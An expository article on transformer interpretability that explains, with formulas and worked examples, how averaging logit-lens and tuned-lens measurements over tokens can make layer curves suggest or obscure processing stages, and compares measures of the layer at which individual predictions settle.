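# How averaging over tokens and prompts hides or creates apparent stages across transformer layers

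## Layers, readouts and claims of processing stages

Large language models pass text through a stack of layers, which researchers often describe as a sequence of stages. A stage is a run of neighbouring layers said to do one kind of work, distinct from that of the layers before and after. In a typical account, the early layers combine word fragments into words and the last layers refine a prediction of what comes next. Much of the evidence comes from layer curves, which plot a measurement against layer number, averaged over many tokens and prompts. Researchers place a boundary between stages where the curve bends or jumps, but the averaged curve may not resemble the curve for any individual token.

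### From prompt to prediction

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Much of this research began with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and, in its largest version, 48 layers. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) compares six open models with 24 to 36 layers and vocabularies of about 128,000 to 201,000 tokens. Given the tokens so far, each of these models assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

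In *J-Space*, Louapre (2026) ran the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" through Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers. The expected answer is "eight", and to reach it the model has to get from webs to spiders and from spiders to legs. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of usually several thousand numbers. Each layer then adds something to the vector at each position. The layer's attention part moves information between positions, which is how the vector at "has" can come to carry information about webs. Its MLP part, a small neural network, works on each position separately.

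The running vector at a position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write the update at layer $l$ as

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_l(h_{l-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_l(h'_l),$$

where $h'_l$ is the stream after attention has made its addition, and where they leave out some rescaling steps for simplicity. The plus signs matter. The stream at layer 20 is the original token vector plus everything that the first 20 layers have written, so one can stop early and look at the running total, or leave out one layer's addition and let the rest of the model carry on.

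After the last layer comes the output step. The model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, and "eight" has logit 5, "a" has 3 and "been" has 1. Their probabilities are then about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Sorting the tokens from highest to lowest logit gives each one a rank, and the token with rank 1, here "eight", is the top-1 prediction. The logit margin is the logit of the eventual answer minus that of its strongest rival, which is 5 − 3 = 2 if the eventual answer is "eight". Margins and probabilities are continuous metrics because they can change by small amounts, while top-1 correctness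 is a threshold metric because the prediction is either correct or not.

### Reading the layers in between

Nothing prevents a researcher from applying the output step too early. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried this on GPT-2 and named the method the logit lens. In the notation of Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, the provisional prediction at layer $l$ is

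$$\tilde p_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}_f(h_l)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{LN}_f$ is the model's own final rescaling. The formula gives the prediction that the model would make if every layer after $l$ added nothing.

Louapre listed the eight highest-scoring tokens of this kind for the spider prompt at layers 15 to 30. In the lower layers of that range, the lists contain bland continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". The tokens "spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29, five layers from the end.

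The timing differs for other prompts. In most of the cases nostalgebraist looked at, GPT-2's middle layers already produced a fairly good guess, which the remaining layers refined. But when a text had already used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeated it as far as "say", the model arrived at "plasma" only in the last layers, although the pattern to copy was in the prompt. The post also tracked the rank of the final answer at each layer, because looking only at the top guess misses cases where that answer is third or tenth out of some 50,000 tokens for many layers before it reaches first.

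The logit lens assumes that the middle layers use the format that the output step reads. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate the vector at every layer. No information would be lost, but the lens would show gibberish until the end. A late rise in a logit-lens curve may therefore mean that the model computed the answer late, or only that it converted the answer to a readable format late. A tuned lens reduces this problem by adding a correction for each layer, trained to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final output. A linear probe is a simple classifier, trained on labelled examples rather than tied to the model's vocabulary, that tests whether a chosen property, such as the language of the text or the sense of a word, can be read off the vector at a given layer. Barez and colleagues caution that success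 with any of these three methods shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

### The table behind a layer curve

A transformer makes a prediction at every position in a text, so a long document supplies thousands of cases to measure. Let $i = 1, \dots, N$ index these cases, each a particular token in a particular context, and let $l = 1, \dots, L$ index the layers. Let $y_i(l)$ be the measurement for token $i$ at layer $l$. It could be the logit margin that the lens shows there, a score of 1 if the top-1 prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, or how much removing layer $l$ harms the prediction for token $i$. The results form a table with $N$ rows and $L$ columns.

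A per-token curve is one row of this table. The layer curve is the mean of each column:

$$\bar y(l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i(l).$$

A token's transition layer is the layer around which its curve makes its main change. Some tokens have no transition layer because their change is spread over the whole depth. A related quantity, the settling layer, is the earliest layer from which a token's top-ranked prediction no longer changes. Hu notes that the settling layer differs between tokens and between models.

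Researchers commonly average their measurements, which is often sensible because single measurements are noisy and a reader can't inspect a million of them. But figure captions don't always make clear how much has been averaged. Curth and colleagues point out that two earlier studies of how models use their depth averaged scores over all the tokens of the generated answers. For a worked solution to a mathematics problem, that average includes commas and articles as well as results. Curth and colleagues restricted their own test, a set of puzzles about family relations, to one-token answers so that they could follow the computation at a single position, but they still averaged over stories.

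### The four stages of Lad and colleagues

The term "stages of inference" comes from *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* by Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024). They began with two experiments that damaged models. In one, they deleted a single layer by setting its additions to zero, so that the residual stream passed through unchanged. In the other, they swapped two adjacent layers, so that the layers ran in an order such as 1-2-4-3-5. They ran both experiments at every depth in four GPT-2 models (12 to 48 layers, 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters) and four models from the open Pythia family (24 or 32 layers, 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters).

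The text was a million tokens from random sequences of the Pile, a large public corpus. For each altered model, their measurements included how often its top-1 prediction matched the intact model's (a threshold metric) and the KL divergence between the two models' output probabilities (a continuous metric). KL divergence sums $p \log(p/q)$ over the vocabulary, where $p$ and $q$ are the two distributions. It is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more.

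The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original top-1 accuracy without retraining, but the harm varied greatly by layer. Interfering with the first layer was catastrophic in every model, spreading the predictions thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, while GPT-2 largely kept its predictions. Deleting a middle layer did little harm, and swapping two neighbouring middle layers did even less. Lad and colleagues took this pattern as a hint that layers at different depths do different work, and they combined it with several other measurements to propose four stages.

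| Stage | Supposed work | Main evidence by layer |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins fragments and neighbouring tokens into words and names | Severe harm from deletion or swapping; attention falls mostly on nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds up features of meaning from context | Probes for word sense reach peak accuracy; logit-lens predictions remain diffuse |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns those features into candidate next tokens | Logit-lens predictions narrow and approach the final output; "prediction neurons" appear |
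| Residual sharpening | Removes weak candidates and adjusts confidence | "Suppression neurons" outnumber prediction neurons; MLP outputs grow |

Lad and colleagues use two averages to locate the boundary between the second and third stages. They applied the logit lens at every layer and computed the entropy of each provisional prediction, which measures how widely it spreads its probability. Entropy is zero bits for complete certainty and about 15.6 bits for an even spread over GPT-2's vocabulary. Mean entropy stays high through the early and middle layers, then declines steadily from around the midpoint. Probes that judge whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences do best at about the depth where the decline begins. Lad and colleagues infer that the model has computed word meanings by then but has not yet converted them into a prediction. This is a reasonable reading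 of the averages, but mean entropy would also decline steadily if each token's entropy dropped suddenly, some a third of the way through the model and others near the end. In that case, few tokens' entropy would drop near the midpoint.

The damage curves are averages in the same way. For the largest GPT-2 model, one curve reduces a table of about a million rows and 48 columns to 48 numbers. The attention measurements average over tokens and over the attention heads within each layer.

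One part of the evidence avoids this problem because it involves no averaging over tokens. Lad and colleagues identified prediction and suppression neurons from the model's weights alone, by checking whether a neuron's output strongly raises or strongly lowers the scores of a small set of tokens. Across 16 models, prediction neurons begin to appear near the midpoint and become denser until suppression neurons overtake them in the final layers. This is good evidence that layers differ in the neurons they contain, but it doesn't show at which layer the model uses those neurons on a given token.

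Lad and colleagues come close to saying that tokens may change stage at different layers. In the 2025 revision, they call the stage boundaries approximate, say that several stages may occur within a single layer, and describe the framework as one of aggregate trends, "whereas individual tokens may follow distinct processing paths". They had already warned in the first version that averaging over tokens could hide effects in particular classes of token. They don't say outright in either passage that the boundary may fall at layer 10 for one token and layer 30 for another, and the averaged curves could not show how much the boundaries vary between tokens. In the abstract of the version published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, they call the whole account a hypothesis.

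That account is now dated, and the models it was built on were already small when it appeared, but it has become a starting point for newer work. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) looked for stages in models that run the same block of layers several times before answering. They found that the stages often repeat within each pass, so that one loop resembles the full depth of an ordinary model. One of the four models they studied, Huginn-0125, matched no ordinary model they knew of. Their measure of how widely attention spreads is again a mean over token positions. In summarising earlier research, they write that the behaviour of layers can "change sharply in depth", which is firmer than anything in the caveats of Lad and colleagues.

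A layer curve can hide abrupt changes or make gradual ones look abrupt. When each token's prediction changes abruptly but at a different layer, the average changes smoothly, and a reader may wrongly conclude that each prediction changes little by little. A reader may also mistake a jump in the curve for the start of a new stage when the underlying scores were rising gradually and the jump comes from a pass/fail measure, which changes only when the right answer overtakes its rivals. Critics have raised the same objection, with model size in place of layer number, to claims of emergent abilities, which researchers report as absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.

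## How an average of sharp steps becomes a smooth curve

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone plotted measurements against layers. They averaged the scores of many animals or people at each trial and took the smooth curve to show how learning proceeds. *Slow or sudden*, a review of learning curves in neuroscience, traces the objections back to Krechevsky, who argued in the 1930s that only the study of individuals gives valid information about their behaviour. In the 1950s, Estes warned that infinitely many different sets of individual curves can produce the same mean curve.

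Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, illustrate this effect with 50 simulated learners. Each learner sorts objects at about chance level until a certain block of trials, then jumps to nearly perfect accuracy. The jump comes at block 50 of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 32 blocks. Mean accuracy rises smoothly across the session, although no learner improves gradually. Averaging over a transformer's tokens can likewise produce a smooth curve across layers if each token changes abruptly but at a different layer.

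### The layer curve as a count of steps

Suppose that a measurement is 0 for token $i$ at every layer before its transition layer $T_i$, and 1 from that layer onwards. The mean over $N$ tokens at layer $l$ is then just the share of tokens that have already stepped:

$$\bar y(l) = \frac{\#\{i : T_i \le l\}}{N} = F(l).$$

Statisticians call $F$ the cumulative distribution of the transition layers. Its rise from one layer to the next is

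$$\bar y(l) - \bar y(l-1) = \frac{\#\{i : T_i = l\}}{N},$$

the share of tokens that step at exactly layer $l$. The slope of the layer curve therefore shows how the transition layers are distributed. It gives no information about how fast any token changes.

Suppose a model has 32 layers and processes 1,600 tokens, and a different 100 of them step from 0 to 1 at each layer from 9 to 24. The mean stays at 0 through layer 8, then rises by 1/16 per layer, reaching 0.5 at layer 16 and 1 at layer 24. Each token makes its whole change in a single layer, but the plotted mean rises gradually across half the model's layers. The bend in the curve at layer 9 doesn't show where a typical token changes either, since only one token in sixteen changes there.

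One model's average layer curve may be steeper than another's because its individual tokens change faster or because they change at more similar layers. *Revisiting Hebb* describes a similar case in two memory experiments, one verbal and one visual, in which people recalled a repeated list. Estimates of the individual learning curves showed that the experiments differed mainly in how many people learned the list and when they began, and that people learned at similar rates once they began.

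Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, reports both quantities for a real model, the 12-layer GPT-2 Small. Using a tuned lens on 204,800 tokens of encyclopedia text, he measured how often the top-1 prediction was correct after each layer and recorded the layer at which each token's prediction was first correct. He numbers the layers 0 to 11, and the table groups some of them.

| Layers | Accuracy after the last of them | Gain in accuracy (points) | Tokens first correct here |
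|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 0 | 3.5% | 3.5 | 3.5% |
| 0 | 9.0% | 5.5 | 6.2% |
| 1–4 | 12.6% | 3.6 | 5.3% |
| 5–6 | 19.0% | 6.4 | 7.4% |
| 7–9 | 34.9% | 15.9 | 17.8% |
| 10–11 | 39.0% | 4.1 | 6.7% |

The last two columns would match if every token stepped once and stayed correct. They nearly match, but first arrivals add up to about 47 per cent of tokens while final accuracy is 39 per cent, because about 8 per cent of tokens were correct at some layer and wrong at the end. The mean is therefore the share of tokens that have become correct minus the share that have since become wrong.

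Balogh calls layers 7 to 9 the "decision" phase because accuracy rises fastest there, by 5 to 6 points a layer. More tokens become correct in these layers than in any others. But of the tokens that are ever correct, only 38 per cent become correct there, and nearly half had already been correct before layer 7. The phase describes how many predictions become correct at each depth, and most individual predictions become correct outside it. Balogh's own three examples all do: "Lincoln" after "Abraham" is in place at layer 0, "moon" overtakes "planet" at layer 10, and "second", in a prompt about the speed of light, ranks first only at layer 11.

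### Two populations with one mean

Now replace the 1,600 stepping tokens with 1,600 that all change gradually and in unison. Each one stays at 0 up to layer 8, follows

$$y_i(l) = \frac{l-8}{16}$$

from layer 8 to layer 24, and stays at 1 after that. The mean of identical curves is the curve itself, so the new layer curve matches the old one at all 32 layers. Measuring a million more tokens would not help to separate the two cases, because it would only trace the same line more exactly.

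Biologists face the same ambiguity when they measure a whole tissue at once. *Ciona Brachyury proximal and distal enhancers have different FGF dose-response relationships* reports that a gene's total activity in sea-squirt embryos fell gradually as the dose of a drug rose. The gene might have been switching off completely in more and more cells, or becoming slightly less active in all of them. The study calls these mechanisms "switch" and "fade". The researchers had to measure single cells to tell them apart, and they note that both can occur together.

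For the tokens, the difference shows in the spread around the mean. At layer 12 of the step population, a quarter of the tokens are at 1 and the rest are at 0. In the shared-slope population every token is at 0.25. The variance across tokens, which is the average squared distance from the mean, captures this. In the step population a share $F$ of the tokens lies at distance $1-F$ from the mean, and a share $1-F$ lies at distance $F$, which gives

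$$F(1-F)^2 + (1-F)F^2 = F(1-F).$$

| Layer | Mean of both populations | Step population | Shared-slope population | Variance, steps | Variance, shared slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | All at 0 | All at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.25 | A quarter at 1 | All at 0.25 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.5 | Half at 1 | All at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.75 | Three quarters at 1 | All at 0.75 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 24 | 1 | All at 1 | All at 1 | 0 | 0 |

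With real data the last column would be near zero rather than exactly zero, because tokens never behave quite alike.

The comparison works only for a continuous metric. If the measurement is top-1 correctness, every entry in the table of tokens and layers is 0 or 1. Each entry equals its own square, so the variance at a layer where a share $p$ of predictions is correct is always $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$, whether the underlying change is gradual or sharp. Suppose that every token's logit margin rises by a quarter of a logit at each layer, but that the tokens start from different levels, so that 100 margins cross zero at each layer from 9 to 24. Scoring these predictions as correct or incorrect produces exactly the same table as the step population, even though no margin jumps. A variance of $p(1-p)$ in accuracy data is therefore not evidence of sharp transitions.

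### Changes that take several layers

Most real cases probably lie between an instant step and a slope that all tokens share. To describe them, let $g$ be a curve that rises from 0 to 1 around zero, and let each token follow this curve shifted to its own centre, so that $y_i(l) = g(l - T_i)$. If $p(t)$ is the distribution of the centres, and we treat depth as a continuous scale, the slope of the mean is

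$$\bar y'(l) = \int p(t)\, g'(l-t)\, dt = (p * g')(l).$$

The star stands for convolution, which places a copy of the slope $g'$, a small hump, at each centre, weights it by the share of tokens centred there, and adds up the copies. The sum looks like the distribution of centres if the humps are narrow, and like the change in a single token if the centres nearly coincide. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula with training time in place of depth.

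The slope of a curve that rises from 0 to 1 has a total area of 1, so it is itself a distribution over layers, and its standard deviation is a natural measure of the curve's width. When one convolves two distributions, their variances add:

$$w_{\text{mean}}^2 = w_{\text{token}}^2 + \sigma_T^2,$$

where $w$ is a width and $\sigma_T$ is the standard deviation of the centres.

Suppose that each token follows the logistic curve $g(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x/s})$, where $x$ is the distance in layers from the centre of the token's change and the scale $s$ is one layer. The slope of this curve, treated as a probability density, has a variance of $\pi^2 s^2/3$, or about 3.3, and a standard deviation of about 1.8 layers. If the tokens' centres have a standard deviation of 5 layers, the slope of the mean curve has a variance of 25 + 3.3 = 28.3 and a standard deviation of about 5.3 layers. A single token goes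 from 10 to 90 per cent of its change in 4.4 layers, while the mean curve takes between 13 and 14 layers if the centres follow a normal distribution.

The width of each token's own change hardly affects this result. If each token changed instantly, the mean would still be 5 layers wide instead of 5.3. The mean would also be 5.3 layers wide if all the tokens shared one centre and each changed over a width of 5.3 layers. The layer curve fixes only the sum of two variances, one from the spread of the centres and one from the tokens' own slopes, so it sets an upper limit on the typical width of a token's change but no lower limit. In the 32-layer example, this sum is 21.25 for both populations, but all of it comes from the centres in one and from the slopes in the other.

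Averaging also moves the apparent start of a change. The textbook chapter *Combining Information from Multiple Participants* simulates 100 learners who stay at chance and then improve in a straight line. They improve at similar rates, but their starting times vary widely, with a standard deviation of 20 trials. The mean appears to show learning from the first trial, along a smooth curve that no learner follows. The simulation closely matches results that Hayes published in 1953 on rats learning to distinguish levels of brightness. Similarly, a curve averaged over tokens starts to rise at the layer where the first tokens change and levels off where the last ones do.

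The argument doesn't need all tokens to share one curve. If the curves differ in width, the rule for variances still holds with the average of the squared widths in place of $w_{\text{token}}^2$. Hu has some evidence that the curves share a common shape once rescaled. In the two models he examined for this, the entropy of a token's logit-lens prediction first rises with depth and then falls. The rescaled falling parts lie close to one logistic curve, which accounts for about 91 per cent of the variation for the median token. In the same two models, the mean KL divergence from the final prediction falls gradually with depth. But the layers at which tokens settle also vary widely, so that gradual fall doesn't show that each token's prediction approaches its final form gradually.

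A logistic shape also gives an exact formula for the cases between the two populations. Its slope satisfies $g' = g(1-g)/s$, a property that *The determining role of covariances in large networks of stochastic neurons* (2022) uses for the thresholds at which nerve cells respond. Rearranged, this is $g^2 = g - s\,g'$, and averaging over tokens gives the variance at each layer:

$$\mathrm{Var}(l) = \bar y(l)\,\big(1-\bar y(l)\big) - s\,\bar y'(l).$$

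When $s$ is zero, the changes are instant and the formula reduces to $F(1-F)$. When all the centres coincide, the two terms cancel and the variance is zero. For the tokens above, with a scale of 1 and normally distributed centres, the mean rises by about 0.075 per layer at its midpoint, so the variance there is 0.25 − 0.075 = 0.175. That is 70 per cent of the 0.25 that instant steps would give, even though each token takes more than four layers to complete most of its change.

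So a large variance shows that tokens differ, but not that each one jumps. Two separate clusters of values would not show that either. Birtwistle, Rauch and colleagues (2012), in *Emergence of bimodal cell population responses*, found two clusters in how strongly cells responded to a growth factor. A model reproduced the clusters with cells that each respond gradually but contain different amounts of the relevant proteins, although biologists usually take such clusters as a sign of a switch inside each cell. Tokens that change gradually but have widely separated centres would likewise bunch near 0 and 1 at a middle layer. To rule this out, a researcher has to follow the same tokens from layer to layer.

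### Unequal, repeated and reversed changes

The derivation so far gives every token one step of size 1. Logit margins are not so uniform. If token $i$ steps by an amount $\Delta_i$, the layer curve rises at layer $l$ by

$$\bar y(l) - \bar y(l-1) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,T_i=l}\Delta_i,$$

and tokens with large steps count for more. Suppose that nine tokens in ten gain 1 logit each, at layers spread evenly from 5 to 22, while the remaining tenth gain 9 logits each, all at layer 20. The mean creeps up by 0.05 logits a layer and then leaps by 0.95 at layer 20. It shows a clear boundary at a layer where 85 per cent of the tokens do nothing.

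If all tokens step at the same layer but by different amounts, their mean is also a single step at that layer, with the average height. Under a general rule that Estes gave in 1956, averaging preserves the form of a curve if each parameter stands alone or multiplies a quantity that depends only on the horizontal axis. Step size multiplies the curve, but the transition layer $T_i$ is inside the function, as in $g(l-T_i)$, so variation in timing changes the shape of the mean. Rescaling each token's curve to run from 0 to 1 removes the differences in step size, and the benchmark $F(1-F)$ applies only after this rescaling.

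A token may also change in several steps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, measured how well models of different sizes predict individual tokens, and found that most tokens improve at several sizes rather than one. If the same is true across layers, the slope of the layer curve reflects how many steps happen at each layer, not how many tokens change there. Having more steps per token also reduces the variance. With $k$ equal steps per token, at layers drawn independently from the same distribution, the variance is $F(1-F)/k$, so four steps reduce it at the midpoint from 0.25 to about 0.06. A token that makes sixteen equal steps, one at each layer from 9 to 24, follows the shared slope exactly. There is no natural point between one step and sixteen at which a change stops being sharp, so a researcher has to specify how much of the change must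 happen within how many layers for it to count as sharp.

Averaging causes a different kind of error when each token's measurement rises and then falls. Suppose each token's value is 1 for four consecutive layers and 0 elsewhere, and the tokens fall into sixteen equal groups, one starting its burst at each layer from 9 to 24. At any layer from 12 to 24, four of the sixteen groups are active, so the average stays at 0.25 for 13 layers. This plateau looks like a long stage of moderate activity, although each token is fully active for only four layers.

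Researchers who record brain waves have to allow for this effect. The electrical response that follows a mistake has a higher average peak when people try to be accurate than when they try to be fast. *Larger error negativity peak amplitudes for accuracy versus speed instructions* points out that the individual responses might be equally strong in both conditions but more scattered in time when people hurry, which would lower the average peak.

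Some layer curves for language models do rise and fall. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) used the logit lens to track the probability of a word that a 28-layer model had been told not to produce. Across the cases where the model complied, the probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell. The curve alone doesn't show whether it fell a little in every case or collapsed in some and stayed high in others.

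A smooth mean can also hide individual paths that wander up and down. In one area of the monkey brain, average activity ramps up while the animal decides which way a cloud of dots is moving. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded up to 203 neurons there at once, which let them follow single decisions. In these, the activity wandered up and down. Its variance grew with time, and its values at different moments were correlated, much as expected for a random walk with a steady drift. Logit margins that zigzag from layer to layer while drifting upwards would also average into a smooth ramp.

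### What a sharp mean implies

A sharp average curve is more informative about individual tokens than a smooth one. Suppose that every token's curve rises from 0 to 1 without ever decreasing, and that the mean rises by 0.9 between two neighbouring layers. If a share $q$ of the tokens made half of their change or less between those layers, the mean could rise by at most $1 - q/2$, so $q$ can't exceed 0.2. At least 80 per cent of the tokens must therefore make more than half of their change there, so neither steps at scattered layers nor gradual slopes can produce such a curve.

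The proof depends on both conditions. In the example with unequal steps, a tenth of the tokens produced a leap because their range was nine times that of the others. Reversals can have a similar effect, because the mean stays flat at a layer where as many tokens fall as rise. If the rises and falls of nine tokens in ten cancelled out at every layer, and the remaining tenth all stepped up at layer 20, the layer curve would jump at layer 20 and stay flat everywhere else.

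## The layer at which each token's prediction settles

The width of an averaged curve depends largely on how far apart in depth individual tokens change, so the next step is to measure the layer at which each token changes. Several groups have done this since 2024 and found large differences between tokens. But they measure different things, and the choice of measure can shift the result for a single token by more than half of the model's depth.

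### One trajectory, six different layers

Take again the prompt about the animal that spins webs, this time in an imaginary ten-layer model whose whole vocabulary is "eight", "a" and "been". The logit lens gives these probabilities:

| Layer | "eight" | "a" | "been" | Rank of "eight" | JS divergence from final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 3 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.65 |
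| 3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 3 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 2 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 1 | 0 |

The simplest measure is the first layer at which the model's final answer ranks top, which is layer 5. But later layers may overwrite a top-ranked token, as *PatchLens* (2026) points out, and here "a" takes the lead at layers 6 and 7. The settling layer disregards such temporary leads. If $\hat v_i(l)$ is the top-ranked token for case $i$ at layer $l$, and $L$ is the last layer, the settling layer is

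$$\ell_i^* = \min\{\, l : \hat v_i(l') = \hat v_i(L)\ \text{for all}\ l' \ge l \,\},$$

which gives layer 8.

*Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) calls the settling layer the saturation layer, and *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) calls it the prediction depth, a term from research on image classifiers. Lioubashevski and colleagues count a token as saturated only if its prediction stops changing before the last layer. Hu's formula above also allows the last layer, so every token has a settling layer.

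A more lenient measure is the first layer at which the answer enters the top $k$ tokens. With $k = 2$ this is layer 4. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) uses $k = 50$ for words that name emotions, and calls the result the "vocabulary-commitment layer". The median such layer was 23 over 90 cases in the open model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The term "commitment" overstates the result, since 49 other tokens may still rank higher at that layer.

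One can also ask when the whole distribution comes close to the final one. The last column of the table shows the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence,

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) - \tfrac12 H(p) - \tfrac12 H(q),$$

where $H$ is entropy. In bits, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common. A loose limit of 0.5 gives layer 3, where "eight" is still the least likely of the three tokens. A strict limit of 0.05 gives layer 9.

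Finally, *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a "collapse depth", the layer at which the entropy of the logit-lens prediction falls below a limit, regardless of the final answer. With a limit of 0.9 bits, this gives layer 1, where the prediction is fairly confident but wrong. The same token can therefore get layer 1, 3, 4, 5, 8 or 9, depending on the definition.

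### Settling without a sharp change

Under any of these measures, a prediction can settle without a sharp change. In the table, the probability of "eight" climbs from 0.02 to 0.867, and its largest rise in one layer is 0.20, less than a quarter of the total. A second token's distribution could stay the same from layer 1 through layer 7, then take its final form at layer 8. Its settling layer would also be 8, so a researcher who records only settling layers couldn't distinguish the gradual change from the sudden one.

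A wide spread of settling layers shows only that tokens settle at different layers, not that each token changes abruptly at the layer where it settles. As with top-1 accuracy, logit margins that rise gradually from different starting levels can produce the same spread as margins that jump. A token whose margin rises gradually has a settling layer but no transition layer.

Recording several measures for each token better distinguishes sudden changes from gradual ones. For the token whose prediction jumps, every measure except the entropy limit gives layer 8. For the token whose prediction changes gradually, the same five measures range from layer 3 to layer 9.

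### Timing in generated text

Hu measured settling layers in text that six open models generated from nine prompts, three each about metallic glasses, machine learning and films. The share of tokens that settled in the top quarter of the layers ranged from 33 per cent in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to 85 per cent in gpt-oss-20B, and it exceeded half in five of the six models. In gpt-oss-20B, the median token settled 87 per cent of the way through the 24 layers. The mean settling layer was lower than the median in five models because a few tokens settled much earlier than the rest.

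In one run of 2,048 tokens, Llama fell into a short cycle and produced only 45 different tokens, so its low figure of 33 per cent largely reflects repetition. The high figures may be somewhat inflated, because Hu used the logit lens, which can miss an answer that a middle layer already holds in another format.

The logit-lens prediction changes both before and after the layer at which its top-ranked token settles. Hu found that the prediction's entropy drops around the middle of the stack, while the top-ranked token is still changing. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) shows that, in models that predict protein sequences, the top prediction is often final well before the last layer, while the KL divergence from the final distribution keeps falling.

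Hu's study doesn't establish how sharply a single token's prediction settles. The gradual fall in the mean divergence can't show this. The entropy curves share a logistic shape only after rescaling, which removes their widths, so a fall over two layers and one over ten can fit that shape equally well.

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses late convergence as a measure of reasoning effort. It calls a token "deep-thinking" if its JS divergence from the final distribution first falls to 0.5 or less in roughly the last 15 per cent of the layers. In one answer by GPT-OSS-120B, words such as "and" and "is" converged early, while the tokens that followed a "+" or an "=" converged late. The answer "13" also converged late when it first appeared, but converged at gradually earlier layers once the model had written it.

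In two attempts by the same model at one competition problem, deep-thinking tokens made up 13.9 per cent of the wrong answer and 19.0 per cent of the right one. Both shares are much smaller than Hu's 85 per cent for gpt-oss-20B. The models, texts and bands of layers all differ, but part of the gap is probably due to the different measures, because a distribution can come within 0.5 of its final form long before the top-ranked token stops changing.

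The rule that Chen and colleagues describe as a strict notion of settling records only the first time the divergence falls below the limit. They track the lowest divergence so far, so a later rise doesn't count. In the table for "eight", a limit of 0.2 would give layer 5, although the divergence is back above 0.2 at layer 6.

Across eight model variants and four benchmarks in mathematics and science, the share of deep-thinking tokens in a response had an average correlation of 0.687 with accuracy. Chen and colleagues sorted the responses into five bins and correlated the bin averages, which removes most of the variation between individual responses and makes high correlations easier to obtain. The correlation also depends on the distance measure. For GPT-OSS-120B on one mathematics competition, replacing JS divergence with KL divergence changed it from 0.869 to −0.698. At higher reasoning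 settings, the same model had a smaller share of deep-thinking tokens and got more answers right, and Chen and colleagues warn that the share may not be comparable between models or settings. The share also doesn't measure how suddenly predictions settle, because divergence can cross 0.5 through either a slow decline or a sudden drop.

### Common words, rare words and facts

Much of the variation follows the kind of word the model is about to produce. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) cut Wikipedia paragraphs at random points and used a tuned lens to follow the rank of the token that the model finally predicted. They collected 100,000 of these openings for each model and word class. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives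 did so at around layer 20.

However, a first-crossing measure is biased towards common words. At Pythia-6.9B's first layer, more than 75 per cent of the top-ranked tokens are among the ten most frequent in the language, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers change about 80 per cent of these early predictions. If a model's early layers rank "the" first in almost any context, the measure will record a very early crossing whenever the final prediction is "the".

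Gupta and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with the last crossing of each rank limit. Function words still came first, so they settle earlier as well as appear earlier. The researchers also checked whether the tuned lens itself was producing the common words. When they retrained it with the influence of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, "the" was still the second most frequent early prediction. With the logit lens, however, most top-ranked tokens in the early layers are rare, so repeating the first-crossing measurement with that lens might show a much smaller head start for function words.

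Questions of fact show a different pattern, in which the first token of a multi-token answer settles at the latest layer. In "The Statue of Liberty is located in New York City", the model has to settle on "New" before it can use it to predict "York". In Pythia-6.9B, the first, second and third tokens of three-token answers first became the top-ranked prediction at about layers 27, 20 and 12 on average. One-token answers did so at around layer 15.

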